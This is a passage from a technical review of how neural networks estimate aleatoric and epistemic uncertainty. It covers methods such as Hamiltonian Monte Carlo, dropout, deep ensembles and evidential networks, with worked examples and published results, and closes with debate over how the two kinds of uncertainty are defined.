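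Yi and Bessa also got mixed results when they compared the two remedies. Natural parameters gave a higher test log-likelihood than β = 1 on six of eight standard datasets. On eight sets of images, where the comparison was with β = 0.5, natural parameters sometimes failed badly. Their log-likelihood on pictures of skin was −2,345, against −8.19 for β = 0.5. They did much better on one set of chair pictures whose test angles differed from the training angles, with a log-likelihood of −5.07 against −79.55.

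### Training the variance separately

Yi and Bessa's own scheme, which first appeared in 2025, changes the order of training:

1. A network learns the mean with the noise variance held constant, which amounts to squared error.
2. With that mean fixed, another network learns the noise variance from the squared errors.
3. With the noise variance fixed, a Bayesian neural network, which has a distribution over its weights, learns an improved mean and the epistemic uncertainty.

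Steps 2 and 3 can then repeat with the improved mean, and in their experiments two rounds were enough.

The loss in step 2 is new. If the mean is correct and the noise follows a bell curve, the squared errors follow a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers whose average is the noise variance. The variance network outputs the distribution's two parameters, a shape α and a rate λ, and estimates the noise variance as α/λ. If α were fixed at one half, the loss would be the Gaussian loss for a fixed mean. The method differs from that loss because it lets α vary and outputs a rate instead of a variance.

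To test the noise estimates, Yi and Bessa simulated how a material responds to a changing load, so they knew the true noise. They ran their scheme with three different losses in step 2. The table gives the relative error of the mean and the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions for 50 and 1,000 training sequences. Lower is better for both measures.

| Loss in step 2 | Error of the mean, 50 | Error of the mean, 1,000 | Distance, 50 | Distance, 1,000 |
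|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 24.67% | 5.76% | 0.0426 | 0.0104 |
| Natural parameters | 16.26% | 6.13% | 0.0361 | 0.0099 |
| Gamma | 15.05% | 4.82% | 0.0210 | 0.0067 |

The Gamma loss scored best throughout, although the distance also counts errors in the mean and so doesn't test the noise estimate alone. On all eight image sets, where the true noise is unknown, ensembles trained in this order had a higher test log-likelihood than jointly trained ensembles. The same was true on five of the eight standard datasets. The extra training time is modest. Two rounds on the material data took 378 seconds, compared with 410 for joint training with five trial values of β.

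Separate training avoids the trap on Seitzer's sine wave, because a mean network trained on squared error fits that curve. It doesn't remove misfit caused by too little data or too simple a model. Step 2 would still record the straight line's errors as noise, and step 3 would then give those points less weight. Overfitting can instead make the noise estimate too low, because the squared errors come from the same points that the mean was fitted to. If the mean passes through all of them, the squared errors are zero and the variance network can't learn the noise from them.

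### Outcomes that do not follow a bell curve

Neither squared error nor a single bell curve suits the ferry that takes either 8 or 12 minutes, because both centre on 10 minutes, which no crossing takes. A mixture density network outputs several bell curves and a weight for each, and its predicted density is the weighted sum:

p(y) = α₁ N(y; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + α_K N(y; μ_K, σ_K²)

N is the density of a bell curve, and the weights α are positive and add up to 1. All of them can change with the input. Training again minimises the negative log of the density at the actual outcome.

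The variance of the mixture is the weighted average of the σ² values plus the weighted variance of the μ values. An ensemble's variance is calculated the same way, but there the spread of the μ values reflects epistemic uncertainty about which time is right. Within one network, the gap between 8 and 12 minutes represents predicted variation in crossing times, so it counts as aleatoric.

*Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) recommends mixtures for scientific problems with up to about 20 output values and fewer than 10,000 training examples. In one of the paper's tests, an object could end up at any of three gravitational attractors. The network used one bell curve for each attractor, so the curves' weights showed how likely each destination was from a given start. The user must choose the number of curves, and a curve that settles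 on a single training point can still shrink towards zero variance.

Quantile regression doesn't assume a shape for the noise distribution. A network can learn, for example, the value that 90 per cent of outcomes stay below. Its loss is 0.9 for each unit by which an outcome exceeds the prediction and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. Raising the prediction slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 per unit for every outcome above it and increases the loss by 0.1 per unit for every outcome below. The loss is therefore lowest when nine times as many outcomes lie below the prediction as above it. Predictions for the 5 and 95 per cent levels give a 90 per cent interval.

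This loss has no variance term, so a large predicted variance can't reduce a point's influence. Misfit still looks like noise, though. Flat quantile lines fitted to the noiseless sine wave would sit at about −0.99 and 0.99. Conformalized quantile regression, which Gillis and Trappenberg date to 2019, measures how far held-out outcomes fall outside the interval between two quantile lines and adjusts its width. That corrects how often the interval contains the outcome, but it doesn't separate noise from misfit.

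### Noise in class labels

A classification network needs no extra output to estimate the noise, because the entropy of its softmax probabilities already does so. Training usually minimises the log loss, which over many labels is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true class frequencies. But with only one label per picture, a flexible network can push the probability of every training label towards 1, so the estimated noise falls towards zero, much as a predicted variance does when the predicted mean passes through every training point.

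Kendall and Gal extended the variance output to classification by adding noise to the logits, the raw scores that go into the softmax. The network predicts a mean and a variance for each logit, draws several noisy sets of scores and averages the resulting probabilities. If one of two classes leads by 2 points, its probability is 0.88 without noise. If the lead has a standard deviation of 3, the average probability drops to about 0.72. A noiseless lead of 0.94 would give almost the same probability, so in a two-class problem we can't tell noisy scores from close ones using a single label. The added noise affects training more than it helps identify the source of the uncertainty.

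Several labels for the same picture provide direct evidence of the noise. If seven of ten annotators choose "cat" and three choose "dog", the network can train on the shares 0.7 and 0.3 instead of a single label. The entropy of these shares, 0.88 bits, is then a target for the network's noise estimate. With ten annotators, each share has a standard error of about 0.14. Entropy calculated from only a few labels also tends to be too low, and with one label it is always zero.

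Disagreement among annotators is not quite the same as noise in the outcome. In APPA-REAL, a collection of face photographs that Yi and Bessa used, several people guessed the age of each face. The spread of their guesses shows how ambiguous the face looks to them, but it may not match the spread of real ages among people with similar faces, and all the guesses could be too low.

With the spread of labels taken as the true noise, the estimate from Yi and Bessa's scheme had a Wasserstein distance of 13.50 from it, compared with 18.56 for joint training with the β loss and 20.39 for joint training with a Bayesian network. Better noise estimates didn't make the model distribution reliable. The 95 per cent intervals from the scheme's epistemic uncertainty contained the target only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the jointly trained Bayesian network.

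### Noise estimates far from the training data

The loss includes only the training inputs, so the variance output at any other input is an extrapolation. Many networks output the logarithm of the variance and extend it in roughly a straight line beyond the data. If the logarithm falls by 1 over the last two units of the training range and keeps falling at that rate, the predicted variance 20 units further on is about 22,000 times smaller. If it rises at that rate instead, the predicted variance is about 22,000 times larger, though in either case the real noise might be the same as before.

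Aleatoric estimates have behaved differently across experiments with unfamiliar inputs. Kendall and Gal's estimate hardly changed when they applied their depth network to indoor scenes. Yi and Bessa's aleatoric estimate rose along with their epistemic estimate when the test images differed from the training images, and they suspect that part of the rise was spurious. No one knew the true noise in the new images in either case, so the stable estimate could be as wrong as the one that rose.

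## Estimating uncertainty about the model

A network can learn to estimate noise from the scatter of outcomes around its predicted mean. The data contain no comparable signal for epistemic uncertainty, so methods for estimating it either build a distribution over models or predict in some other way where the network is likely to be wrong.

Some of these methods supply function samples, while others supply only a separate score for each input. Suppose a river will stay either high or low all next week, and the model's predictions leave both possibilities open. Function samples would include some curves that stay high and some that stay low. Seven daily scores would look the same as if each day were uncertain independently of the others.

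### Sampling the posterior

The forecaster had three candidate chances of rain, so applying Bayes' rule meant dividing by a sum of three terms to make the posterior probabilities add up to one. For a network, the sum becomes an integral over every possible setting of the weights, which nobody can calculate. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) describes two ways around this, sampling and optimisation.

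The sampling approach is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the possible settings in random steps. After enough steps, it has visited each region roughly in proportion to the region's posterior probability. Deciding whether to accept a step requires only the ratio of two posterior densities, and the unknown integral cancels in that ratio.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is an efficient version. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, compare it to a particle sliding over a surface whose shape comes from the posterior density. Each new sample takes three steps:

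1. Give the current weights a push in a random direction.
2. Follow the particle's path in many small steps, calculating the gradient over the whole training set at each one.
3. Accept the end point with a probability that corrects for the error of using finite steps, or else keep the old weights.

Every sample is a complete network, so the method supplies function samples. If run for long enough, it draws from the exact posterior, but this takes an enormous amount of computation. Izmailov and colleagues applied it to a 20-layer classifier and 40,960 photographs from CIFAR10. Each sample took 70,248 small steps. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. This produced 720 networks and took about 61 million passes through the training set. They used 512 specialised processors, and they recommend the method only as a reference for judging methods that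 need less computation.

Even with that much computation, the chains didn't fully agree. For about 91 per cent of the predicted class probabilities, a standard check found little more variation across chains than within a single chain. But some individual weights varied far more across chains than within them. The chains were therefore more consistent in the functions they sampled than in the weights, and predictions depend only on the functions.

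The samples also show disagreement that an average hides. On some test photographs, the chain alternated between networks that gave the correct class a probability near 1 and networks that gave it a probability near 0. Each network was very confident, so the uncertainty was visible only when their predictions were compared.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo measures uncertainty about the weights, given a network design, a prior and a noise model, but not uncertainty about those choices. An accurate posterior also doesn't guarantee good predictions. Izmailov and colleagues found that a single conventionally trained network did better on heavily corrupted photographs than the whole set of sampled networks.

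### Fitting a simpler distribution

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The usual version gives each weight its own bell curve, with an adjustable mean and standard deviation, which doubles the number of values to learn. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from this simpler distribution to the posterior. The unknown integral only adds a constant to that divergence, so it again drops out. The remaining loss has two terms, one for how badly networks drawn from the bell curves fit the data and one for how far the bell curves have moved from the prior. Drawing a value for every weight gives one network, and a prediction takes one pass through each network drawn.

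Separate bell curves can't represent weights that depend on each other. Suppose the data fix the sum of two weights almost exactly but barely constrain either one, so that their posterior correlation is −0.99. The best pair of independent bell curves then has about a seventh of the true standard deviation for each weight. If the prediction at a new input depends on the difference between the two weights, the variance computed from these curves will be 1 per cent of the correct value.

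The posterior of a large network has many modes, which are separate regions of weights that fit the data well. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work by Fort and co-workers showing that the distributions fitted by common variational methods tend to concentrate around one mode, so they miss the uncertainty about which mode is right.

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. It measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the final weights and fits a bell curve that is narrow where the curvature is high. The bell curve narrows as data accumulate. If each training example adds 4 to the curvature for some weight, 100 examples give a total of 400 and a standard deviation of 1/√400, or 0.05. With 400 examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.025.

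The full table of curvatures is too large for a network with millions of weights. Practical versions approximate it or restrict it to the last layer, and the last-layer version needs no retraining. That version treats the features, the internal description of the input that the earlier layers produce, as fixed, so its uncertainty estimate leaves out the possibility that those features are wrong.

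Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) fits a joint bell curve to the weights recorded during the final phase of training. The weights keep moving in this phase, even though the loss has levelled off, because each update uses a different batch of examples. SWAG needs one training run, and each prediction takes one pass per set of weights drawn from the curve. However, the curve's spread reflects how far the weights moved, which depends partly on the size of the updates. Like the Laplace approximation, SWAG covers only one mode. MultiSWAG repeats the procedure from several random starts to cover more modes.

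### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was introduced to prevent overfitting. It switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training update. Gal and Ghahramani also used it during prediction. Their method runs the same input through the network many times, each time with a new random pattern of missing units, called a mask. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their variance is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The basic regression version then adds a constant noise variance to get the total variance.

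Each dropout mask defines one network, so keeping the mask fixed across all inputs gives a sample of a function. Drawing new masks at every input gives only an uncertainty score for each input. The method requires no change to a network already trained with dropout, and it uses one forward pass per mask. Gal and Ghahramani justify it by proving that dropout training amounts to variational inference with a distribution that randomly sets columns of the weight matrices to zero.

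The main objection is that the spread depends largely on the dropout rate, which the user usually chooses. Suppose 100 units each contribute 0.1 to an output of 10. Dropping each with probability 0.1, and scaling up the rest to keep the average at 10, gives a standard deviation of 0.33. This calculation doesn't involve the number of training examples. If every contribution doubles, the output rises to 20 and the standard deviation to 0.67, even though the model has lost no information.

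*Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) found in experiments that the epistemic estimate didn't change with the amount of training data, and that it grew with the size of the output, especially when dropout came just before the last layer.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves the first effect with an example. If every training example is copied a thousand times, the average loss for each setting of the weights stays the same, and so do the best weights. The dropout masks also keep the same probabilities, so the spread doesn't change. A Bayesian who treated the copies as new observations would become much more certain. The paper calls the example "somewhat contrived", but the problem is general because a fixed dropout rate doesn't depend on the data.

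The proof assumes that the penalty on large weights stays fixed, and the Bayesian interpretation of dropout partly answers it on this point. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, the implied noise variance is proportional to the number of examples times the strength of that penalty, so doubling the data under the same penalty doubles the implied noise variance. To keep the noise the same, the user would have to halve the penalty. That could change the weights and, through them, the spread, but it would not change the masks.

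*Concrete Dropout* (2017) learns the dropout rate during training. In one test, the data followed the line y = 2x + 8, with noise of standard deviation 1. As the training set grew from 10 points to 10,000, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, the epistemic spread shrank and the noise estimate approached 1. This answers the claim that dropout spread can't shrink with data, but it doesn't show that the spread shrinks as fast as it should. With a thousand times more data, the uncertainty about a straight line should fall by a factor of about 32. In the 100-unit example, lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the standard deviation by only about a third, so most of the fall would have to come from changes in the weights.

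The masks also produce similar networks. According to *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), the masks add variety but explore the possible weights too poorly to represent the posterior, especially far from the training data.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and co-workers proposed in 2017, uses separate training runs instead of random masks. Each member has the same design and training data but a different random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Ensembles commonly have five members, which take five times as much computation to train and run as one network. Each member is a function sample, so getting a sixth sample from an ensemble of five requires another training run.

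Ensemble members trained from different starting weights tend to reach different modes, which is the usual explanation for why ensembles capture uncertainty that variational inference and dropout miss. Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles matched the predictions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo more closely than standard variational inference did. More efficient versions of ensembles can lose this variety among members. In BatchEnsemble, members share all but a few of their weights, and Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding that they compute almost the same function.

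The recipe has no prior or posterior, so it is not obvious why disagreement between networks trained from different seeds should measure epistemic uncertainty. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, address this with the bootstrap, a standard way to find out how much an estimate would change if the data had been different. They give the training examples random weights, retrain, and repeat, then estimate epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information calculated from the resulting networks. They prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, this estimate matches the Bayesian value.

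They then split this estimate into a part due to the reweighted data and a part due to the seeds. A deep ensemble varies only the seeds, so it should register only the second part. On photographs, skin lesions and news articles, that is roughly what they found:

| Data | Data part relative to seed part | Ensemble estimate relative to seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble estimate and seed part |
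|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

These ratios suggest that an ensemble captures between about 54 per cent (skin lesions) and 78 per cent (CIFAR10) of the bootstrap total.

The proof supports this result less than it seems to, because it assumes that one setting of the parameters is best and that training finds it. If that were true, the seed would make no difference, and the seed part would be zero. In the experiments the seed part is the larger one, so those networks don't satisfy the assumption. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumption is doubtful for deep networks.

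### When disagreement misses the epistemic term

Robin Young's June 2026 preprint, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that ensemble disagreement depends on the training procedure, not on epistemic uncertainty. It proves this for two extreme cases.

The first concerns networks trained on many data sets, so that they can take a new data set as input and predict a further outcome. Suppose each data set has a hidden switch that sets the probability of label 1 at one input to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. All the examples in the data set come from another input, where the labels are fair coin flips whatever the switch's position. The examples give no information about the switch, so the best forecast for the first input is 0.5. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.531 bits out of a total of one bit, the same as for the two ensemble members that predicted 0.9 and 0.1.

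A prediction of 0.5 uniquely minimizes the log loss here. Every well-trained member approaches it, so the disagreement between members falls to zero and the entropy split counts the whole bit as noise. In an ensemble drawn from the posterior, half the members would predict 0.9 and half 0.1, giving the correct epistemic uncertainty of 0.531 bits. When Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem, the estimated epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.33 bits to 0.0005 as training became 3,000 times longer, although the true value stayed the same.

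The other case is a model with more weights than training examples, so that many settings of the weights fit perfectly. Suppose a linear model has two weights and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its one noiseless training example has inputs (1, 0) and outcome 3. Training moves w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ at its random starting value, because the second input is zero. At a new input of (1, 2), the ensemble members predict 3 + 2w₂, so the variance of their predictions is four times the variance of the starting values of w₂. That makes the ensemble's variance 0.04 if the starting values have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 4 if they have a standard deviation of 1.

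The data are the same either way. The correct Bayesian variance depends on how large w₂ could plausibly be, which the prior specifies. Young proves in general that the ensemble's variance is the correct variance multiplied by (α/τ)², where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and τ is that of the prior. In tests with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members, the measured variance followed this formula with a typical error of 1.9 per cent. It equalled the correct variance only when α equalled τ.

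Jain and Bates's ensembles and the seed part of their bootstrap estimate both come from networks with the same kind of random starts. If those starts were scattered too widely or too narrowly, both quantities would be wrong, but their ratio could still be close to 1. The close match confirms that ensembles measure variation between seeds, but doesn't show whether that variation is the right size.

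A known remedy is to draw each member's starting weights from the prior and add a penalty that pulls its weights back towards those values during training. In the linear example, this makes α equal to τ. Gillis and Trappenberg note that these anchored ensembles recover the exact posterior only under restrictive conditions.

Young's second theorem covers linear models without noise, in which the seed affects only the directions that the data don't constrain. In a deep network, the seed can also affect which features the network learns. Young places practical ensembles between the two extremes. The theorems therefore show that disagreement can be far too small or far too large, but they don't give the error for any particular deep ensemble.

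### Uncertainty added to a single network

Training many networks separately takes a lot of compute, so several methods use a single network and put the randomness near its output. One of them, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of the network's features. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, and its uncertainty typically grows with distance from the data.

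This works only if unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features. An ordinary network trained on dog breeds might give a cat the same features as a terrier, and the output layer would treat the cat as familiar. SNGP uses spectral normalisation to limit how much each layer can stretch distances, which helps keep distant inputs from ending up close together. The resulting uncertainty estimate reflects an input's distance from the training data, as measured in the features, but not uncertainty about whether the features themselves are right.

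In SNGP, the output-layer weights are random. By default, SNGP adjusts the class scores with a formula based on their variance, so a prediction takes one pass and produces only a score. To sample a function, a user can draw a set of output weights and use the same weights for every input. Drawing new class scores at each input would not work, for the same reason that changing dropout masks doesn't.

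An epinet, proposed by Osband and colleagues, is a small network attached to a main one. It takes the main network's features and a short list of random numbers, called the index, and adds a correction to the main network's output. Each index, held fixed across inputs, gives a different function sample. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the added computation as small. They also ask how much the samples from this whole family of methods can differ, since they share most of the main network, including its features.

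### Methods that give only a score

For classification, evidential networks use no random sampling and output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over class probabilities with one positive parameter for each class. The relative sizes of the parameters set the average probabilities. Their total, known as the evidence, sets how tightly the distribution clusters around that average, and a low total represents high epistemic uncertainty. With two classes, the parameters (1, 1) make every probability equally plausible, while (100, 100) put nearly all the weight close to one half.

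For each input, one pass through a single network gives a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. We can draw class probabilities from that distribution, but nothing connects the draws at different inputs, so they don't form a function.

The objection to these networks is that their training losses don't reward accurate epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that half the labels at some input are "cat" and half are "dog", and that the network outputs equal Dirichlet parameters for both. Some evidential losses average the log loss over the Dirichlet distribution, which gives 1.443 bits for parameters (1, 1), 1.004 bits for (100, 100), and values approaching 1 bit as the parameters grow without limit. The loss therefore falls as epistemic uncertainty shrinks toward zero, whether the network has seen ten examples or ten million. Other losses score only the average probability, so (1, 1) and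 (100, 100) both give exactly 1 bit, and the loss doesn't determine how much evidence the network reports.

In both cases, something else has to determine the amount of evidence, usually a penalty that the designer adds to keep it low. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman proved in 2022 that minimising the loss doesn't reward faithful estimates of epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2026) cites this result and later analyses to support its conclusion that the penalty largely controls the estimates. On that view, the estimates can rank inputs, but their size has no meaning of its own.

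Two variants use outside information. Prior networks also train on examples of unfamiliar inputs, so they depend on how well those examples represent the unfamiliar inputs they later receive. Posterior networks estimate how common an input's features were in the training data and assign less evidence when those features were rare.

Direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, or DEUP, estimates epistemic uncertainty without a distribution over models. Lahlou and co-workers define this uncertainty as excess error, the expected loss of the network's prediction minus the loss of the best possible prediction. A second model learns to predict the network's errors from examples the network did not train on.

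DEUP can detect errors that ensemble disagreement misses. For the straight line fitted to a noiseless sine wave, the excess error at each crest is about 1, although an ensemble of such lines would barely disagree. But DEUP needs a reliable noise estimate. If that estimate came from a variance output trained together with the line, the excess would vanish. Repeated measurements at the same input, where possible, would avoid this problem. The second model's accuracy also depends on the errors it was trained on, and its predictions for inputs far from that training data are extrapolations.

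The table sorts the methods by what they supply. Where Gillis and Trappenberg give a cost relative to one ordinary network, it follows theirs.

| Method | What varies | Cost | Ignorance registered | Supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | All weights | Up to millions of passes through the data | Weights, wherever the chain reaches | Function samples |
| Variational inference | All weights, usually independently | About double to train, one pass per draw | Weights, near one mode | Function samples |
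| Laplace | All weights or the last layer | Curvature calculation after training | Weights, near one mode | Function samples |
| SWAG | All weights | One training run, one pass per draw | Movement of the weights late in training | Function samples |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are missing | Ordinary training, one pass per mask | Effect of removing units | Function samples if the mask stays fixed |
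| Deep ensemble | Starting weights and data order | One training run and one pass per member | Differences between training runs | One function sample per member |
| SNGP | Output-layer weights | About one network | Distance from the training data | Score by default, function samples if the weights are drawn |
| Epinet | Random index | One network plus a small one | Differences possible with shared features | Function samples |
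| Evidential network | Nothing | One network, one pass | Mostly what the penalty or outside information adds | Score |
| DEUP | Nothing | A second model | Excess error, including shared mistakes | Score |

### Errors that every member shares

An early version of the paper by Jiménez and colleagues appeared in 2025 under the title *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*. It takes issue with every method that measures epistemic uncertainty by the spread of a model distribution. The argument starts from five reasons why a trained network may differ from the truth:

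- Approximation error: no network of the chosen design matches the true relation.
- Estimation bias: limited data and penalties on complicated fits push trained networks away from the best one available.
- Data uncertainty: a different sample of training data would have led to a different network.
- Procedural uncertainty: a different seed would have led to a different network.
- Distributional uncertainty: the network meets inputs or relations that differ from those in its training data.

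Approximation error and estimation bias affect all members alike, so disagreement between members doesn't reveal them. The noise estimate includes them instead, as it did for the straight line. Large networks can represent almost any function, so approximation error matters little for them. Jiménez and colleagues therefore stress estimation bias, which remains even when the network could represent the true function.

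They demonstrate this on a curve with one input between 0 and 1. Below 0.4 the curve oscillates quickly and has almost no noise. Above 0.4 it is smooth, and the noise grows. A deep ensemble smoothed over some of the oscillations, and in that region it estimated far too much noise and very little epistemic uncertainty. Someone relying on these estimates would conclude that more data would not help there, although that is where it would have helped most.

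Jiménez and colleagues measured the uncertainty, apart from bias, that ensembles miss. They generated 20 new data sets from the same curve and trained ten networks with different seeds on each. They then used the law of total variance to split the variance of the 200 networks' predictions into a data part and a procedural part. An ordinary ensemble of ten captured only the procedural part. The other methods they tested, including ensembles trained on resampled data, also gave estimates below the full variance overall. Some Bayesian methods gave higher estimates when data were scarce, but Jiménez and colleagues attributed this to a failure to learn the curve. The test needs new data sets, which a simulation can provide. For real data, they approximated it by cutting one large data set into separate pieces.

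Jiménez and colleagues advise users to treat all such estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. Their advice assumes that variation between seeds counts as epistemic uncertainty, as Jain and Bates also assume. Young counts only uncertainty about the true relation. By that definition, an ensemble can also overestimate epistemic uncertainty, and in the linear example it does so whenever the starting weights are more widely scattered than the prior.

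## Whether the two kinds can be defined apart

Jiménez and colleagues and Young disagree about what "epistemic" means. The usual definition rests on three claims:

- Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible.
- Epistemic uncertainty disappears as training data accumulate.
- The two kinds together make up the total.

Kendall and Gal described epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data", which Young calls the most-cited definition in the field. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review comparing how physicists and machine-learning researchers use the terms, helps explain the definition's appeal. Machine-learning researchers usually know little about the process that produced their data, such as photographs of cats and dogs. They use "the model" to mean the trained function or the class it comes from, so their uncertainty about the model concerns parameters that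 more data would pin down.

### Noise that better measurement removes

Gruber and colleagues point out that a die roll, a common example of pure chance, is a physical process. Someone who knew the die's starting position and every rotation could predict the number. With no measurements, the result has an entropy of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. A camera that narrowed it down to two equally likely faces would leave one bit, and complete measurements would leave none. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues make the same point about a coin toss in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025).

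Gruber and colleagues avoid the debate about determinism by fixing the inputs. They define aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y | x), the variance of the outcome Y among cases with the same recorded inputs x, and call all other uncertainty epistemic. Rolling the die more times doesn't reduce Var(Y | x) for a fixed x. Filming the die changes the question, because it adds the die's movements to x. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, likewise describes adding an input as reformulating the problem.

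Adding an input can also create epistemic uncertainty. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a second feature that separates two overlapping classes leaves more empty space between the examples. If 100 examples are spread evenly over ten intervals of one feature, each interval contains ten examples. Dividing the second feature into ten intervals as well gives 100 cells with an average of one example each.

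Other researchers fix the model class as well as the inputs, and define aleatoric uncertainty as the error that the best model in the class would still make with unlimited data. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 post by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci on the ICLR Blogposts site, shows that this definition conflicts with one that fixes only the inputs. For the straight line fitted to a noiseless sine wave, the leftover variance of 0.5 is aleatoric if the class contains only straight lines, but the aleatoric uncertainty is zero by Gruber's definition.

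Haußmann and colleagues accept that the distinction depends on the model class, and note that a richer model can find structure in what looked like noise. Fixing only the inputs seems safer, because otherwise a team could increase the "noise in the data" by choosing a worse model.

Fixing the set of possible inputs doesn't always settle whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the bank closes but doesn't say which branch. The answer varies given only that question, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric, but the chatbot can reduce it by asking which branch the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the set of possible inputs, all strings of text up to some length, stays the same throughout the conversation, while the current string changes.

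They take the argument from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who hold that the uncertainty turns from epistemic to aleatoric once the modeller stops gathering information. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instead define epistemic uncertainty as whatever the available experiments can reduce. A die roll would then be aleatoric in a casino and epistemic in a laboratory with high-speed cameras. They criticise work by Hou and co-workers that calls the uncertainty in an ambiguous question aleatoric and then recommends asking the user to clarify it.

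### Ignorance that more data leave in place

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young tests the claim about more data on a problem with only two possible inputs, X = 0 and X = 1:

1. A hidden fair coin, J, lands on 0 or 1 and stays there.
2. Every training example has X = 0, and its label comes from a separate fair coin toss, whatever J is.
3. At X = 1, the label equals J.
4. The task is to predict the label at X = 1.

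The best forecast is one half, so the total uncertainty is one bit. Someone who knew J would have no uncertainty, so the aleatoric part is zero and the mutual information is the whole bit. A single label at X = 1 would remove this uncertainty, but a million more examples at X = 0 would leave it unchanged because the labels there carry no information about J. The hidden switch in Young's ensemble experiment was a noisy version of this problem, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at X = 1.

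So the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, mutual information, contradicts the usual definition. The bit is epistemic according to the measure but not according to the definition, because more training data don't remove it. If there are only two kinds, it must then be aleatoric, even though one label eliminates it.

Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows J. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data from the same source. Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data from a different source. The table applies this division to four problems, each with a total uncertainty of one bit.

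| Problem | Aleatoric | Sample-reducible | Mechanism-reducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss of a fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss of a coin whose bias could equally be anything from 0 to 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 | 0 |
| Label at X = 1, no noise | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Label at X = 1, probability 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.531 |

Real training sets rarely leave a region completely empty, but Young shows that a nearly empty region has almost the same effect. Suppose one training example in 10,000 comes from X = 1 in the noisy version. Young's bound implies that after 7,800 examples, at least a quarter of the 0.531 bits of epistemic uncertainty remains on average. Deliberately collecting ten labels at X = 1 reduces the expected epistemic uncertainty to less than 0.01 bits.

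The usual calibration checks don't detect the problem either, because across many data sets of this kind, the label at X = 1 turns out to be 1 in half of them, which matches the forecast.

More data can increase epistemic uncertainty. Suppose J and the outcome are independent fair coin flips, and a sensor reports only whether they match. The outcome has one bit of uncertainty both before and after the sensor reading. Before the reading, all of it is aleatoric, because knowing J would not help predict the outcome. The reading makes all of it epistemic, because knowing J would then determine the outcome.

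Young found a smaller increase in a simulation of smooth curves. The candidate curves behaved alike within the training range but could vary by different amounts outside it. As the number of training examples grew from 2 to 32, the epistemic uncertainty at a point outside the range rose from about 0.017 to 0.021 bits.

This leads to a statistical test. If data from the current source can't distinguish between the candidates, epistemic uncertainty never falls as those data accumulate, so a clear fall shows that the data can distinguish between them. In simulations, the test gave the right answer in all ten runs on a problem where the data could help and in all ten runs where they could not. The absence of a clear fall proves less, because the uncertainty may be falling too slowly to notice. The test also needs a trustworthy estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Young could calculate it in the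 simulations, but Young's ensemble results are a reason not to rely on disagreement between ensemble members to estimate it.

One reply is that "reducible" has always meant reducible by some data, including data from X = 1. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction and that most researchers would say it if asked. But the definition then has to specify which data, as the three-part division does. In practice, researchers often assume more of the same data when they validate a method by showing that its epistemic estimate shrinks as the training set grows, as Kendall and Gal did. At least one widely used method builds that decrease into its formula. An active-learning system that responded to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more from X = 0 would waste its whole labelling budget.

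### Whether the two kinds cover everything

Gruber and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as all uncertainty that is not aleatoric, so the two kinds together cover everything. Epistemic uncertainty then includes errors that more data from the same source will not remove. Suppose a hospital trains a model on readings from a thermometer that runs half a degree too high, and later replaces it with an accurate one. More readings from the old thermometer would not correct the errors caused by the switch. Gruber and colleagues list measurement error, missing inputs, missing data and changes after training among the sources of uncertainty that a simple two-way split doesn't treat properly.

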